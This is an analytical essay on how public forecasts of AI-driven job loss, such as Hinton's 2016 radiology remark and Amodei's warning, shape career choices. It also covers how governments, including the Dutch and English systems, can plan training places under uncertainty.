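Sometimes any forecast would be wrong once announced. Suppose newspapers ignore a predicted surplus of workers below 10%, and the actual surplus is then 15%, but they cover a prediction of 10% or more so heavily that the surplus ends up at 5%. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that forecasters can deal with this problem by choosing their announcements partly at random. Someone who tossed a coin between announcing 9.9% and 10% would be right on average, but each announcement would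 miss by about five points. Perdomo accepts that forecasts can pass tests like being right on average and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. Such forecasts would not help a student who chooses a career once. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, had already found that a correct public prediction may not exist even in a well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data.

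Listeners' reactions matter much less when a forecast is only about what a machine will be able to do. Software will read scans about equally well however many students avoid radiology, although a shortage of radiologists might encourage companies to invest in it. But forecasters who predict a surplus or shortage of workers can't ignore how listeners will react.

### Accuracy and good results are different aims

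The accurate forecast in the example still leaves the profession with 12.5% too many workers. A forecaster who wanted no surplus would have to lie and announce 33%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this influence steering, and distinguish it from learning, or getting better at predicting people as they are. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) also separates accuracy from the wish to bring about a particular outcome. Doctors who predict that a patient will fall ill usually hope that treatment will prevent the illness.

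Philosophers disagree about whether scientists may use forecasts to steer people. In *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic*, Van Basshuysen, White and colleagues (2021) studied the Imperial College London model that showed in March 2020 how far demand for intensive care could exceed the number of beds. The British government changed its strategy immediately, and the projections may also have persuaded people to see less of each other. Van Basshuysen and colleagues argue that changing the course of an epidemic can count as a success for a model, but only when judged afterwards. They oppose designing a model to produce the behaviour its makers want.

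Eric Winsberg and Stephanie Harvard, quoted in Ortmann's *Performative Paternalism* (2025), argue that influencing people is "never a legitimate purpose for a model", because scientists would be imposing their own values while appearing only to inform. Ortmann replies that scientists who expect people to react to a forecast can't pretend otherwise. If every available forecast would push people one way or another, scientists have to choose, and they should be able to justify their choice.

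The objection to steering people with forecasts seems especially strong for careers, because people disagree about how many workers a profession should have. An exaggerated forecast of a surplus would protect the pay of people already in the profession, but it would harm their customers or patients and the students it deterred who would have done well.

Forecasters can often avoid steering by stating a condition. Van Basshuysen and colleagues distinguish a prediction of what will happen from a projection of what would happen under certain assumptions. "If as many people train as now, there will be 20% too many" can remain true however students react. But people forget the condition. Critics called the Imperial College model too pessimistic because the epidemic was less severe than the model had projected under milder measures, even though the government had ordered a lockdown. Van Basshuysen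 and colleagues think the resulting scepticism may have contributed to the government's refusal that autumn to order the short second lockdown its scientific advisers called for.

They compare the scientists to a doctor who warns a patient to live more healthily. The doctor can't say exactly how long the patient will live, but the warning is still useful. However, a student's career prospects, unlike a patient's health, depend on how many others train for the same profession. If every student obeys a true warning about a surplus, there will be a shortage, and many of them would have done better to ignore it.

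### Which duties are reasonable?

Hardly anyone thinks forecasters may lie. It is less clear how much more they owe.

Students need both a range of dates and a probability to choose sensibly. In the earlier example, a student could have a safe job at $50,000 a year, and the interest rate is 5%. If the student thinks there is an even chance of losing the threatened job to machines within 15 years, that job has to pay about $95,000 to be worth choosing. If the chance is one in ten, $57,000 is enough. A student who is told only that machines will take over the work can't tell which figure to use. Forecasters can say that their probabilities are guesses, which addresses the usual objection that a probability makes a guess look scientific. People can also check a series of rough probabilities against what happens.

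Forecasters should also say whether they are predicting what machines will do or how many jobs will remain. If they are predicting jobs, they should state their assumptions about costs, laws and demand.

Forecasters can say when they are speaking outside their field. Forbidding them to speak outside it would be too strict, since no one is an expert on both neural networks and hospital staffing. According to van Basshuysen's *Performative Power in Science*, a prediction's influence depends on how many people hear it, whether they believe it and how much it matters to them. Weak evidence can therefore be very influential. In 2010 the Harvard economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that economies shrink when public debt exceeds 90% of national income, and politicians used the finding to justify spending cuts. Three years later Thomas Herndon, then a graduate student, and his co-authors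 found a spreadsheet error and other serious flaws in the study.

King and Mertens list several reasons people believe a prediction that have nothing to do with the evidence for it. The person making it may have an impressive reputation, other people may already rely on it, or it may be the only one available. Students who hear a famous scientist predict the end of a profession could believe it for all of these reasons.

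A forecaster who stands to gain from a prediction should say so, although having a stake doesn't make the prediction wrong. Advice needs more support than a forecast, because it also depends on what else the listener could do and how bad each kind of mistake would be. Forecasters who learn they were wrong should issue a correction, preferably where the people who heard the original forecast will notice it.

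Professional codes already include several of these duties. Under the American Statistical Association's ethical guidelines, statisticians should work within their competence, disclose conflicts of interest and be open about assumptions and limitations. They should also correct serious errors promptly and, where appropriate, tell the people relying on the results. But these guidelines are for people who analyse data, and nobody can enforce them against a scientist who gives an opinion on a stage. *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions* (Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen, 2025) argues that people who build, use and regulate predictive software acquire new responsibilities when its predictions shape events. The same reasoning applies to a person whose own predictions shape events.

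### From "better than radiologists" to "stop training"

In 2016, Hinton said the outcome would take five years, or perhaps ten, but he also called it completely obvious, which implied near certainty. He was one of the best-qualified people in the world to predict how well neural networks would read images. But his advice to stop training radiologists also depended on the rest of a radiologist's job, the law, the demand for scans, and whether there were enough radiologists to cover the work until the software was ready. Of these, he mentioned only the supply of radiologists.

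If American programmes had followed his advice and admitted nobody from 2017, they would have lost five classes by now, or about 5,500 radiologists. That is about 15% of the radiologists in a country that already has too few. The advice did little damage only because hardly anyone followed it. He could have said that software would probably soon read many scans well, and that he didn't know what this would do to jobs.

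Commercial interest matters less in this case. Hinton worked part-time for Google in 2016, and the conference was for people who ran or invested in start-ups, so others in the room could profit from the idea. Most of the audience probably knew this, and nothing suggests that it influenced his view.

Lohr (2025), in *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*, reports that Hinton said in an email that he had spoken too broadly. Hinton wrote that he had meant only image analysis but hadn't made that clear, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. The explanation is believable, because in 2017 he had told Siddhartha Mukherjee that radiologists would move from perceptual tasks to more cognitive ones. But it makes his advice to stop training radiologists harder to defend, because hospitals would still need to train people for the rest of the job if software took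 over only image analysis.

In the remarks Lohr reports, Hinton doesn't say whether the advice was also wrong. The clarification came more than eight years after the conference, when students who matched into radiology in 2018 had been out of residency for about two years. It may help today's students, but it came too late for anyone who had chosen another specialty because of what he said.

Hinton now forecasts that, in a few years, AI and radiologists will together interpret most medical images, and that radiologists will be much more efficient. This forecast is closer to his expertise, and it includes no advice. But he gives no probability, and he doesn't say how many radiologists hospitals will want if each can do much more, which is what students most need to know.

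A warning can be useful even when the advice that comes with it is bad. The radiology leaders at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, didn't believe that AI would replace them, but in 2016 they set up a group to study what it might do. By 2025 the department had an AI team of 40 people. One of its tools measures the volume of a patient's kidneys and saves a radiologist 15 to 30 minutes each time. Meanwhile, the number of radiologists at the clinic had grown by 55%, to more than 400. Mayo is famous and can attract staff from other hospitals, so its growth is weak evidence about radiology in general. But its response shows that people can act on a forecast by preparing for AI as well as by avoiding the profession.

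### Should AI leaders keep quiet about jobs?

In 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. He told Axios he was speaking out because most people didn't know what was coming and the companies building the technology had a duty to be honest about it.

This is a serious argument, because the heads of AI companies see what their models can do before anyone else, and saying nothing also affects people's choices. Students who heard no warning would go on relying on older or more optimistic forecasts, such as the official projection for software jobs. Ortmann describes the same dilemma for an economist who expects a bank run. Announcing the prediction could cause the run, but keeping quiet leaves people unprepared.

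The surplus example gives a rough idea of when a warning is better than silence. If a 20% surplus is coming, announcing it reduces it to 8%. If no surplus is coming, the same announcement creates a 12% shortage. When a shortage and a surplus of the same size are equally bad, a warning is better only if the forecaster is more likely to be right than wrong. If a shortage is twice as bad, as it might be in medicine, the forecaster should be at least two-thirds sure before giving a warning.

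Amodei claimed less certainty than Hinton. He said only that the job losses "could" happen, so no unemployment rate in 2030 can prove him wrong. But he did better than Hinton by giving a range of dates and specific figures, and by mainly urging governments and the public to prepare rather than telling students which subjects to avoid. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Amjad Masad of Replit did discourage people from learning to code, although their knowledge of software gave them no special insight into how many programmers employers would want in the 2030s.

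Amodei's forecast of AI's ability to write code was within his expertise, but his forecast of unemployment also depended on how fast employers would adopt AI and what new work they would create. Economists know more about those questions, though they have had little experience of technology improving so quickly. Neither his forecast nor theirs is clearly better for a student to rely on.

Anthropic also sells the technology. A prediction that its models will soon do the work of millions of people suggests to investors and customers that the models are worth paying for. The same prediction can hurt the company by making the public hostile and encouraging regulation, so it isn't obvious whether Anthropic gains more by exaggerating the effect or by playing it down. Listeners can ask for evidence, since guessing at motives won't show whether the prediction is right. Anthropic's economists have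 published some, and it only partly supports the warning.

Reassuring forecasts need the same scrutiny. Huang has criticised gloomy predictions about radiology for scaring people away from the field, but his company sells chips used to run AI and would lose business if fear led governments to restrict the technology.

Lohr reports that leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies expect AI to overtake people at most cognitive tasks within a few years. Their agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they work with similar models and have similar interests, so their forecasts aren't independent. Van Basshuysen uses the term "tyranny of the majority" for cases where many scientists make similar claims that are influential but poorly supported, and together drown out people with better evidence. The forecasts about AI's abilities don't obviously fit that description, since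 several have proved roughly right, but the forecasts about jobs have much less evidence behind them so far.

### In the forecasters' defence

Forecasters can reasonably tell a graduate who took one remark too seriously that adults are responsible for their own choices. Students hear many conflicting predictions, and nobody forces them to believe any one. Most American students who wanted to be radiologists ignored Hinton and did well. This defence is less convincing when the listeners are 15-year-olds choosing an apprenticeship. It fails when officials act on the forecast, since an applicant who can't find a training place because ministers expected AI to do the work had no say in the decision.

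A better defence is that warnings can save people years of wasted training. Anyone who persuaded a young man not to work in a stable in 1910 did him a favour. Forecasters who wait for good evidence on employment will be too late for people whose training takes many years, since a medical student starting now may not qualify as a specialist until the 2040s. Forecasters should therefore be free to speak before they are sure, but they should still say how sure they are, which takes only a sentence.

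Some forecasters would answer that the extra sentence ruins the warning, because people ignore cautious statements. Van Basshuysen quotes the economist Diane Coyle, who observes that "confident statements of extreme views" attract public attention. He accepts that an exaggerated warning can do good if people would have reacted too slowly to an accurate one. But he regards this as luck, and it is hard to see how someone forecasting jobs in 2035 would know how much to exaggerate.

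Exaggeration can also make people less likely to believe the next warning. Ortmann notes that epidemiologists risked losing public trust when their models repeatedly seemed to overestimate infections. Automation forecasters may be losing trust in the same way. The think tank ITIF used the 47% figure to mock predictions of mass job loss, and Hinton's mistake has become a standard reason to doubt new predictions. If software becomes able to read most scans alone in the 2030s, students may take warnings about it less seriously because of what he said in 2016.

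### People who pass a forecast on

Hinton isn't solely to blame for how people remember his forecast. The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Premature Autopsy* quotes his 2016 statement but replaces his remark that it might take ten years with an ellipsis. Lohr's article, in which Hinton clarified the forecast, mentions only the five years. AuntMinnie, reporting the clarification, described the original as a prediction that AI would do everything radiologists can do within five years, even though he had just explained that he meant only image analysis.

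The Pennsylvania Gazette also exaggerates the effect. It reports that graduates of American medical schools filled only 41% of radiology places in 2020, because students had decided the career was too risky. Whatever the source of that figure, programmes filled nearly all their places that year. Readers of such accounts come to believe that he made a more extreme forecast than he did, and that students reacted more strongly than the records show.

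In van Basshuysen's view, scientists are responsible for the content of their predictions and for harm they could have foreseen, while universities, journals, the press and political institutions share responsibility for how much influence those predictions have. That seems fair, since a scientist can't control which ten seconds of a talk people will share. Journalists can report a forecast's dates and conditions, and ask computer scientists who predict job losses what they assume about demand. Conference hosts can invite someone who knows the profession.

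Careers advisers probably have a stronger duty than journalists, because students ask them for personal advice and they know something about each student's circumstances. An adviser can ask what the student would do if automation came ten years later than predicted, and how easily the training would transfer to other work. Advisers should also be wary of giving everyone the same answer, because sending a whole year group away from computing and into nursing could make both choices worse.

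Universities want to fill their courses, so they may play down a threat, but a frightening forecast can also help them justify closing a course that loses money. Such a closure is hard to learn from because, as King and Mertens point out, a self-fulfilling prophecy produces no error signal. The prediction comes true, so nobody looks for the mistake. A university that closes its translation course because it expects no jobs for translators will have no new graduates whose careers could prove it wrong. *Prediction Performativity and Potential Outcomes* similarly warns that a seemingly accurate prediction of high unemployment risk can help cause unemployment.

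Expectations can also change how teachers behave. In an experiment published in 1968, which King and Mertens describe, researchers told teachers at an American elementary school that certain pupils were about to make remarkable intellectual progress. The researchers had picked these pupils, about a fifth of the school, at random. Eight months later, their IQ scores had risen more than their classmates'. Later reviewers have warned against exaggerating such effects, but a university that expects a subject to die could easily speed up its decline by not replacing teachers or by no longer advertising the course. Before closing a course, the university could publish the forecast it is relying on and the evidence behind it. Others could then check the forecast against what happens to graduates of similar courses elsewhere.

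## How can policy allow for forecasts being wrong?

A government that pays for training has to decide how many places to fund even when nobody knows how many workers the country will need. Waiting doesn't avoid the decision, because it keeps the current number in place. But planners can choose a number that does less damage if the forecast is wrong, and they can make that number easier to change later.

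### How many people to train

Suppose planners think a profession will need 60, 100 or 120 new workers, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The need might be only 60 if machines take over much of the work. Each missing worker costs the country three times as much as each surplus one. The average need is 94, so training 94 people may seem sensible.

It is better to ask whether one more place is worth funding. If the country already trains 100 people, there is a 0.3 chance that it will need the 101st, who would then save it 3 units of cost. There is a 0.7 chance that this person will be surplus, which costs 1 unit. The expected gain of 0.9 is larger than the expected loss of 0.7, so the place is worth funding, and so is every further place up to 120. In general, planners should add places until the chance that need is no higher than the number trained reaches

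cost of one missing worker / (cost of one missing worker + cost of one surplus worker)

Here that is 0.75. The chance that training 100 people will be enough is only 0.7, so planners should train 120. Shops use the same rule to decide how much stock to order before they know how many customers will come.

| Number trained | Expected cost if a missing worker costs three times as much | Expected cost if a surplus worker costs three times as much |
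|---|---|---|
| 60 | 102 | 34 |
| 94 | 40.8 | 40.8 |
| 100 | 30 | 42 |
| 120 | 26 | 78 |

Training the average number is never the best choice in this example. The expected shortage and the expected surplus are both 10.2 workers, so the expected cost is 40.8 whichever mistake is more expensive.

If a surplus of workers does more harm than a shortage, the target probability drops to 0.25 and planners should train only 60. This can happen when training is long, narrow and funded by debt. A surplus can leave people in debt after eight years of training for a job that no longer exists, while employers may be able to cover a shortage by recruiting abroad.

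The rule's answer depends on the costs that planners put into it. Training 120 is right only if a missing worker costs more than about 2.3 times as much as a surplus one. Planners may count the wrong costs, because a shortage of doctors harms patients and a surplus harms trainees, while a finance ministry mainly notices the bill for training.

Under this rule, a forecast of automation raises the probability that few workers will be needed. Suppose planners become 70% sure that the country will need only 60 workers, and give the other two outcomes probabilities of 20% and 10%. If shortages are still three times as costly as surpluses, they should train 100. They should cut to 60 only if they are at least 75% sure that 60 will be enough.

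### Planning without good probabilities

Often nobody can give sensible probabilities for the possible futures. Researchers at RAND developed a method called robust decision making for such cases. Analysts test each plan against a large number of possible futures, look for the conditions in which it does badly, and adjust it so that it fails in fewer of them. They often judge plans by regret, which is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best plan for that future.

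In the example, planners who wanted to minimize their largest possible regret would train 105 people. If need turned out to be 60, they would have 45 surplus workers. If it turned out to be 120, they would be 15 workers short, and each missing worker costs three times as much as a surplus one. If the original probabilities were right, this plan would have an expected cost of 29, compared with 26 for training 120. The difference is small, and planners don't have to guess the probabilities to choose this plan. But the answer depends heavily on which extreme futures they include. If they add one in which machines do all the work and need is zero, the number to train falls from 105 to 90.

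Revising a plan regularly can reduce the expected cost of errors more than improving the first forecast. Suppose planners intend to admit 120 people over ten years, at twelve a year, and learn the true need after six years, when they have admitted 72. If the need is only 60, they can stop there with 12 too many instead of 60. The expected cost falls from 26 to 3.6. Real planners rarely learn the true need so early, particularly for doctors, but they can still correct part of a mistake.

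### The Dutch system

The Netherlands revises its medical training numbers on a fixed timetable. Every three years, the Capaciteitsorgaan, a foundation that Dutch healthcare organisations set up in 1999, estimates how many people should start training in most medical professions. Its December 2025 plan covers the 2027 to 2029 intakes. The minister for long-term care replied in May 2026 in a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament (*Arbeidsmarktbeleid en opleidingen zorgsector*, 2026).

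The Capaciteitsorgaan expects new technology to affect how many professionals the country needs, but left it out of the estimates because nobody can yet say by how much. Leaving it out has the same effect on the estimates as assuming that technology will save no staff time beyond existing trends. A separate scenario with faster automation would have shown ministers how much the advice depends on that assumption. The three-year timetable at least limits how long the omission can last.

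Revising a forecast can also cause a large jump in the recommended number of training places. The Capaciteitsorgaan long recommended 2,850 medical school places a year, and it now recommends a maximum of 3,330, an increase of 17%. The government funds 2,984. In May 2026 ministers were still considering whether to pay for the rest, which would cost €97.7 million a year.

When the Capaciteitsorgaan offers several scenarios, the minister can choose between them. In its main estimate for healthcare psychologists, the Capaciteitsorgaan assumed that they would take over work from less specialised colleagues. The minister opposed that change and chose a scenario based on population growth and ageing, which gave 826 places. The minister then subtracted 135 because employers had been training about 16% of these psychologists without state funding. That left 691 funded places. The minister also gave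 the risk of a "pig cycle", another name for a cobweb cycle, as a reason for the subtraction.

The minister was right to count people who train outside the state system, since they add to supply too. But subtracting them works only if employers keep training 135 people a year. If employers stop when money is tight, the country will train fewer than the 826 it planned for.

The Capaciteitsorgaan's estimates also allow for what is feasible. It lowered the number of training places it recommends for doctors who specialise in the care of old people, because too few choose the specialty to fill them. Funding places that will stay empty is wasteful, but a lower target could make the shortage look smaller than it is. Planners could avoid this by publishing the number of doctors the country needs separately from the number they think they can recruit.

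Budget cuts can also override the plan. The minister, Mirjam Sterk, accepted a recommendation to add 99 training places for hospital specialists in 2027, with the largest increases in emergency medicine and neurology. But the coalition government intends to cut €110 million a year from specialist training from 2029. Sterk hopes to know by early 2027 how best to make the cut, according to Erasmus Magazine's *More medical and dentistry students advised, cabinet remains cautious*.

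### Keeping courses open and choices broad

Keeping a small course open insures against a forecast of falling demand being wrong. For example, a hypothetical translation course normally admits 20 students a year and would take three years to reopen. Keeping it open while few students want it costs £200,000 a year, or £1 million over five years. If the university closes it and demand returns, reopening costs £2 million and the country goes without 60 graduates, each worth £50,000 to employers and customers, for a total cost of £5 million. Keeping the course open is therefore worthwhile if the chance that demand will return is above 20%.

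This reasoning supports keeping one or two courses in each language or specialty, but not all of them, because the second course in a subject adds much less insurance than the first. Governments would probably have to pay, since a university that closes its course saves money while employers elsewhere lose the graduates. Rescuing an institution doesn't guarantee that every specialty survives. Monterey's new owner is keeping the school open but dropping several languages from its interpreting degrees.

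Governments can also let people specialise later. Suppose two specialties will each need either 50 or 150 workers, with equal probability and independently of each other. If planners train 100 for each, the total shortage and the total surplus will each average 50 workers. If they instead train 200 people who can enter either specialty once the need is clear, both averages fall to 25, because low need in one specialty can offset high need in the other. However, if AI reduces the need for both at once, broad training doesn't reduce the surplus. Broad training also takes time, and workers who have learned a little of each specialty may be less useful at first.

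The Netherlands already has some training of this kind. Public health doctors there qualify in a first role after two years and can then train for another two to become full specialists, so they don't have to commit to all four years at the start. Dutch hospitals have also split training for specialised nurses and medical support staff into modules. The minister expects this to make staff easier to redeploy and to help recruitment, but says the effect will only become clear in the coming years. The number of people starting these courses has been flat since 2021, so there is no sign yet that modules attract more people.

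### Waiting for measured productivity

England's draft staffing plan relied on savings from AI that hospitals had not yet made. Planners could instead agree to change the number of training places only after measured productivity has changed. Suppose 1,000 people start training each year and a forecast implies that 800 would be enough. If planners wait five years for evidence and the forecast was right, they will have trained 1,000 more workers than needed. If they cut to 800 places immediately and take five years to notice that the forecast was wrong, they will have trained 1,000 too few. When a missing worker costs three times as much as a surplus one, planners should wait unless they are more than 75% sure of the forecast.

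A suitable measure is hard to find. Productivity figures for a whole health service can improve because managers moved patients to cheaper settings, and they don't show whether radiologists or nurses have become more productive. Such a rule could also give professions that want more training places a reason to resist new technology or dispute the figures. The rule would work better if independent statisticians measured the time staff spend on particular tasks before and after hospitals adopt a tool.

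### Would training more radiologists save money?

The Royal College of Radiologists argues that training more people would be cheaper than coping with a shortage. It commissioned a model from the consultancy WPI Economics and reported the results in its *10-Year Workforce Plan call for evidence*. England normally trains about 305 new radiologists a year. The model compares adding training places with getting the same extra work from private reporting companies (90%) and staff overtime (10%).

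| Extra places each year | Savings over ten years | Share of the shortfall filled by year ten |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | £80 million | 56% |
| 61 | £150 million | 60% |
| 150 | £380 million | 73% |

The 30 extra places in the first row probably fill only about 4% of the shortfall, since doubling them to 61 fills only another 4%. The other 52% or so must come from existing training and from the model's assumption that productivity will grow by 1.9% a year. The savings of £80 million over ten years are also modest, at about 3% of what English hospitals would spend on outside reporting, overtime and temporary radiologists at the 2024 rate of £278 million a year. The college has since raised its estimate of the savings from a 10% increase in places to £100 million, according to Healthcare Management's *Call to train up more radiologists to halt 'spiralling' costs*.

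The college acknowledges that the model ignores limits on how many trainees hospitals can supervise. Its shortfall forecast also assumes that demand will grow by 7% a year for five years, although the college puts current growth in imaging at about 5% in the same submission. Demand would be 40% higher after five years at 7%, compared with 28% at 5%.

The bigger weakness is that outside reporting may cost less in future. Private companies mainly read scans, the part of the job that software is most likely to make cheaper. If their prices fall, the savings from training more radiologists will shrink or disappear. The model allows for higher productivity, but the published results don't include a future in which hospitals need far fewer radiologists.

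The Royal College of Radiologists, which represents radiologists, says in *RCR responds to 10-year workforce plan consultation* that AI "will never be able to replace" their expertise. A group that is certain of this has no reason to test its plan against the possibility that it is wrong. The model is still a reasonable basis for a small increase in training. But training helps only after four to six years, so it can't replace outside reporting in the meantime.

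### Sharing the risk with trainees

Better planning reduces mistakes, but trainees still bear much of the cost of those that remain. Income-linked loans relieve them of part of it. Undergraduates who have started courses in England since August 2023 repay 9% of their earnings above £25,000, and the government cancels any remaining debt after 40 years. A graduate who earns £35,000 repays £900 a year. If automation pushes that graduate into a job at £24,000, the repayments stop. With a fixed-payment loan, the graduate would have to keep paying the same amount from a smaller income.

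Such loans don't give graduates back the years they spent training. They also move the loss to taxpayers, and may make students and universities less careful about courses with poor prospects. Publishing graduates' earnings for each course would reduce that risk without making students bear the loss from a wrong forecast they couldn't check.

Wage insurance pays part of the difference when someone loses a job and takes a worse-paid one. Until 2022, an American programme for people who lost work to foreign competition offered it to new claimants aged 50 or over, covering half the fall in pay for two years, up to $10,000 in total. The economists Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and below the age limit, and found that those who could claim went back to work sooner and earned more over the following years.

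The scheme would do little to persuade a student to enter a threatened profession, though. In the earlier example, a safe job pays $50,000, the interest rate is 5% and the yearly risk of displacement is 2%. If a displaced worker can earn $30,000 elsewhere, the student will want $58,000 from the threatened job. Adding $10,000 of wage insurance lowers that to $57,800. Even a scheme that covered half the loss for ten years would lower it only to about $56,000. Wage insurance is therefore better at helping people who have already lost jobs than at preventing shortages of new workers.

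Since automation became a political issue, several American politicians have proposed more support for workers. Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) would tax the technology industry to pay for job training, paid work that leads to a qualification, and a stronger safety net. Erika McEntarfer, a former head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, praised it for covering both people just starting out and those who lose jobs mid-career. Retraining also needs publicity, since half the long-haul drivers in the truck-stop survey overestimated the cost of a community college course.

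In October 2026 Senator Ron Wyden proposed doubling the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). That would help in a general slump, but translators could lose most of their work without raising the national unemployment rate enough to trigger the extension. New graduates usually can't claim unemployment benefits at all because they haven't worked long enough.

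### One official forecast for 800 occupations

Careers advisers can reduce the risk before anyone starts training, but many rely on official projections. In the United States, these come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which projects employment ten years ahead for about 800 occupations. According to the technical note to the bureau's *Employment Projections*, students, parents and counsellors use the figures, and policymakers use them to decide which courses to fund. States build their own projections on the bureau's figures. Oregon's projections use the bureau's assumption that technology will change jobs gradually, according to the Oregon Employment Department's *The Jobs Most Likely to Be Affected by Artificial Intelligence in Oregon*.

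That assumption matters a great deal for AI. The bureau projects past relationships forward, and it warns in its note that its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if technology advances much faster than it has historically. It also assumes full employment in the final year, so its projections can't show a general loss of jobs. If AI raised productivity equally everywhere, the bureau would project more output and the same number of jobs. Unequal gains would change its projections for individual occupations, but the bureau says it has no data to estimate those gains.

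The Bureau of Labor Statistics adjusts its projections for some occupations to account for AI. According to bureau slides, it used published exposure scores to decide which occupations to research, then made cautious changes where the evidence was convincing. Most of the expected changes are in computing, the arts and media, business administration and law, according to the bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*.

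Two earlier cases show how this caution can work out. Machovec, Rieley and Rolen (2025), in *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections*, explain that the bureau made no adjustment for driverless trucks in the 2010s, and the number of truck drivers grew. It did expect digital cameras to reduce the number of people who processed photographic film, and projected a fall of 23.6% between 2004 and 2014, but employment fell by 67%. People who avoided the job because of that projection chose well, but it would have badly misled anyone who concluded that plenty of work would remain.

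Heppner (2024), in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, argues that the Bureau of Labor Statistics often gets the direction of change right but underestimates its size, and that it should publish ranges. The bureau's own review, *Occupational Projections Evaluation*, partly supports him. For 2014 to 2024, the bureau correctly projected whether groups of occupations would grow or shrink 86% of the time. But 18 of the 22 major groups grew, so predicting growth for every group would also have done well. Average growth was 12.9%, about twice the 6.5% the bureau had projected.

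The review also compares the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections with a simple model in which every occupation keeps its existing share of all jobs. For detailed occupations, the bureau's total error was only 7% smaller than the simple model's, and the simple model was closer for 345 of the 820 occupations. The projections therefore contain some useful information about individual occupations, but less than a student might expect from figures given to a tenth of a percentage point. The bureau advises readers to look at the direction and relative size of changes instead of the exact values.

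In its *Employment Projections*, released in August 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects total employment to grow by 3.5% between 2025 and 2035, and computing and mathematical jobs by 7.3%. The bureau also introduced its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026), which sort occupations into four levels of exposure, from low to very high. TechInformed reports that the bureau combined three estimates of what AI could do with two records of what people use Claude and Microsoft's Copilot for. The categories compare occupations with one another and don't predict which jobs will disappear.

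Students may read exposure scores as predictions anyway. The economist Gad Levanon tested two widely used sets of scores against American employment data for 2025 and found that one was modestly correlated with job growth rather than the expected job losses. Clerical and sales jobs fell sharply, while many of the professional and managerial jobs that the scores treat as equally exposed grew faster. The bureau used the same two sets of scores to choose occupations for research.

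However, the bureau's research seems to have improved on them. According to Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026), employment in 18 occupations that the bureau had flagged as exposed fell by 0.2% in the year to May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8%. The 18 included medical secretaries and assistants, whose numbers grew quickly, so employment in the other occupations combined fell by more than 0.2%. One year of data can't show that AI was the cause.

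An adviser who relied on exposure scores could also have given opposite advice a few years apart. Steele and Cruz found that models published since 2020 rate better-paid jobs as more exposed, while some older ones show no such relationship or the reverse. Giving students two or three projections for each occupation, including one in which AI improves much faster than past technology, would be more useful. The bureau regards such adjustments as highly speculative, and its caution is reasonable because people could pick whichever figure suited them. But a single projection based on the historical pace is also a guess about AI, and only the technical note tells readers so.

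### Proposals to track what AI does to jobs

Better data would show sooner when a forecast was wrong. In December 2025 Senator Jim Banks introduced the bipartisan AI Workforce PREPARE Act. According to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026), the bill would add questions about AI to federal surveys, set up a research hub in the Labor Department, and track workers as they move between affected jobs. It would also require employers to say whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff. A Senate subcommittee discussed the bill in July 2026, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027.

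*These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that three states already require companies to disclose AI's part in layoffs. Companies also give reasons voluntarily. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers hire to help laid-off workers find new jobs, counted 142,393 job cuts attributed to AI between January and November 2026, or 21% of all announced cuts, compared with 54,694 a year earlier. These figures depend on what employers choose to say. Some may blame AI because it sounds better to investors than weak sales, while others may avoid mentioning AI for fear of criticism.

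Layoff notices would also miss much of what matters to students, because a company that stops recruiting beginners has no layoffs to report. Liya Palagashvili, a labour economist at the Mercatus Center, told the subcommittee that the data on young workers in exposed fields fit slower hiring better than layoffs. She suggested adding each worker's occupation to the wage records that employers already file, which would show within months whether companies were hiring fewer junior programmers or translators. That would help planners more than a count of layoffs, though it would not show whether AI was the reason.

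The European Commission proposed a European Skills Intelligence Observatory in March 2025 to collect data on the skills employers need and give early warning of shortages. It will need the same kind of detail to succeed, because a university couldn't work out how many programmers to train from a warning that Europe lacks "digital skills".

### When hedging is a mistake

Critics can object that this caution protects established professions and trains people for work that will vanish. The first objection is only partly fair, because extra training places usually threaten the people already in a profession, who earn more when colleagues are scarce. But minimum capacity does protect teachers on unpopular courses, and professional bodies have an interest in any model that recommends hiring more of their members. Governments can reduce this problem by having independent analysts set the probabilities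 and costs, and by ending funding for every protected course on a fixed date unless someone makes a new case for it.

The second charge is more serious, especially if AI continues to improve as quickly as it did in 2026. Planners who assume that the future will resemble the past could keep funding places long after the evidence has changed. The rule at the start of this section doesn't justify that, because under it planners cut places once they are at least 75% sure that need will be low, even when shortages are three times as costly as surpluses.

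The rule also needs to allow for the length of a career. Suppose a missing worker costs 3 units a year, a surplus worker costs 1, and a career lasts forty years. If machines take over the work ten years after someone qualifies, training that person avoids 30 units of shortage costs but adds 30 units of surplus costs over the remaining thirty years. Leaving aside the cost of training, it is worthwhile only if the work lasts longer than ten years. A doctor who starts specialist radiology training in Britain in 2027 should qualify in about 2032, so on these figures the training would be worthwhile only if hospitals needed that doctor beyond about 2042.

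The result changes a great deal if displaced workers can find other work. If the radiologist could move into other medical work within five years of losing the job, the loss from being surplus would be only 5 units, and the training would be worthwhile after less than two years of work as a radiologist.
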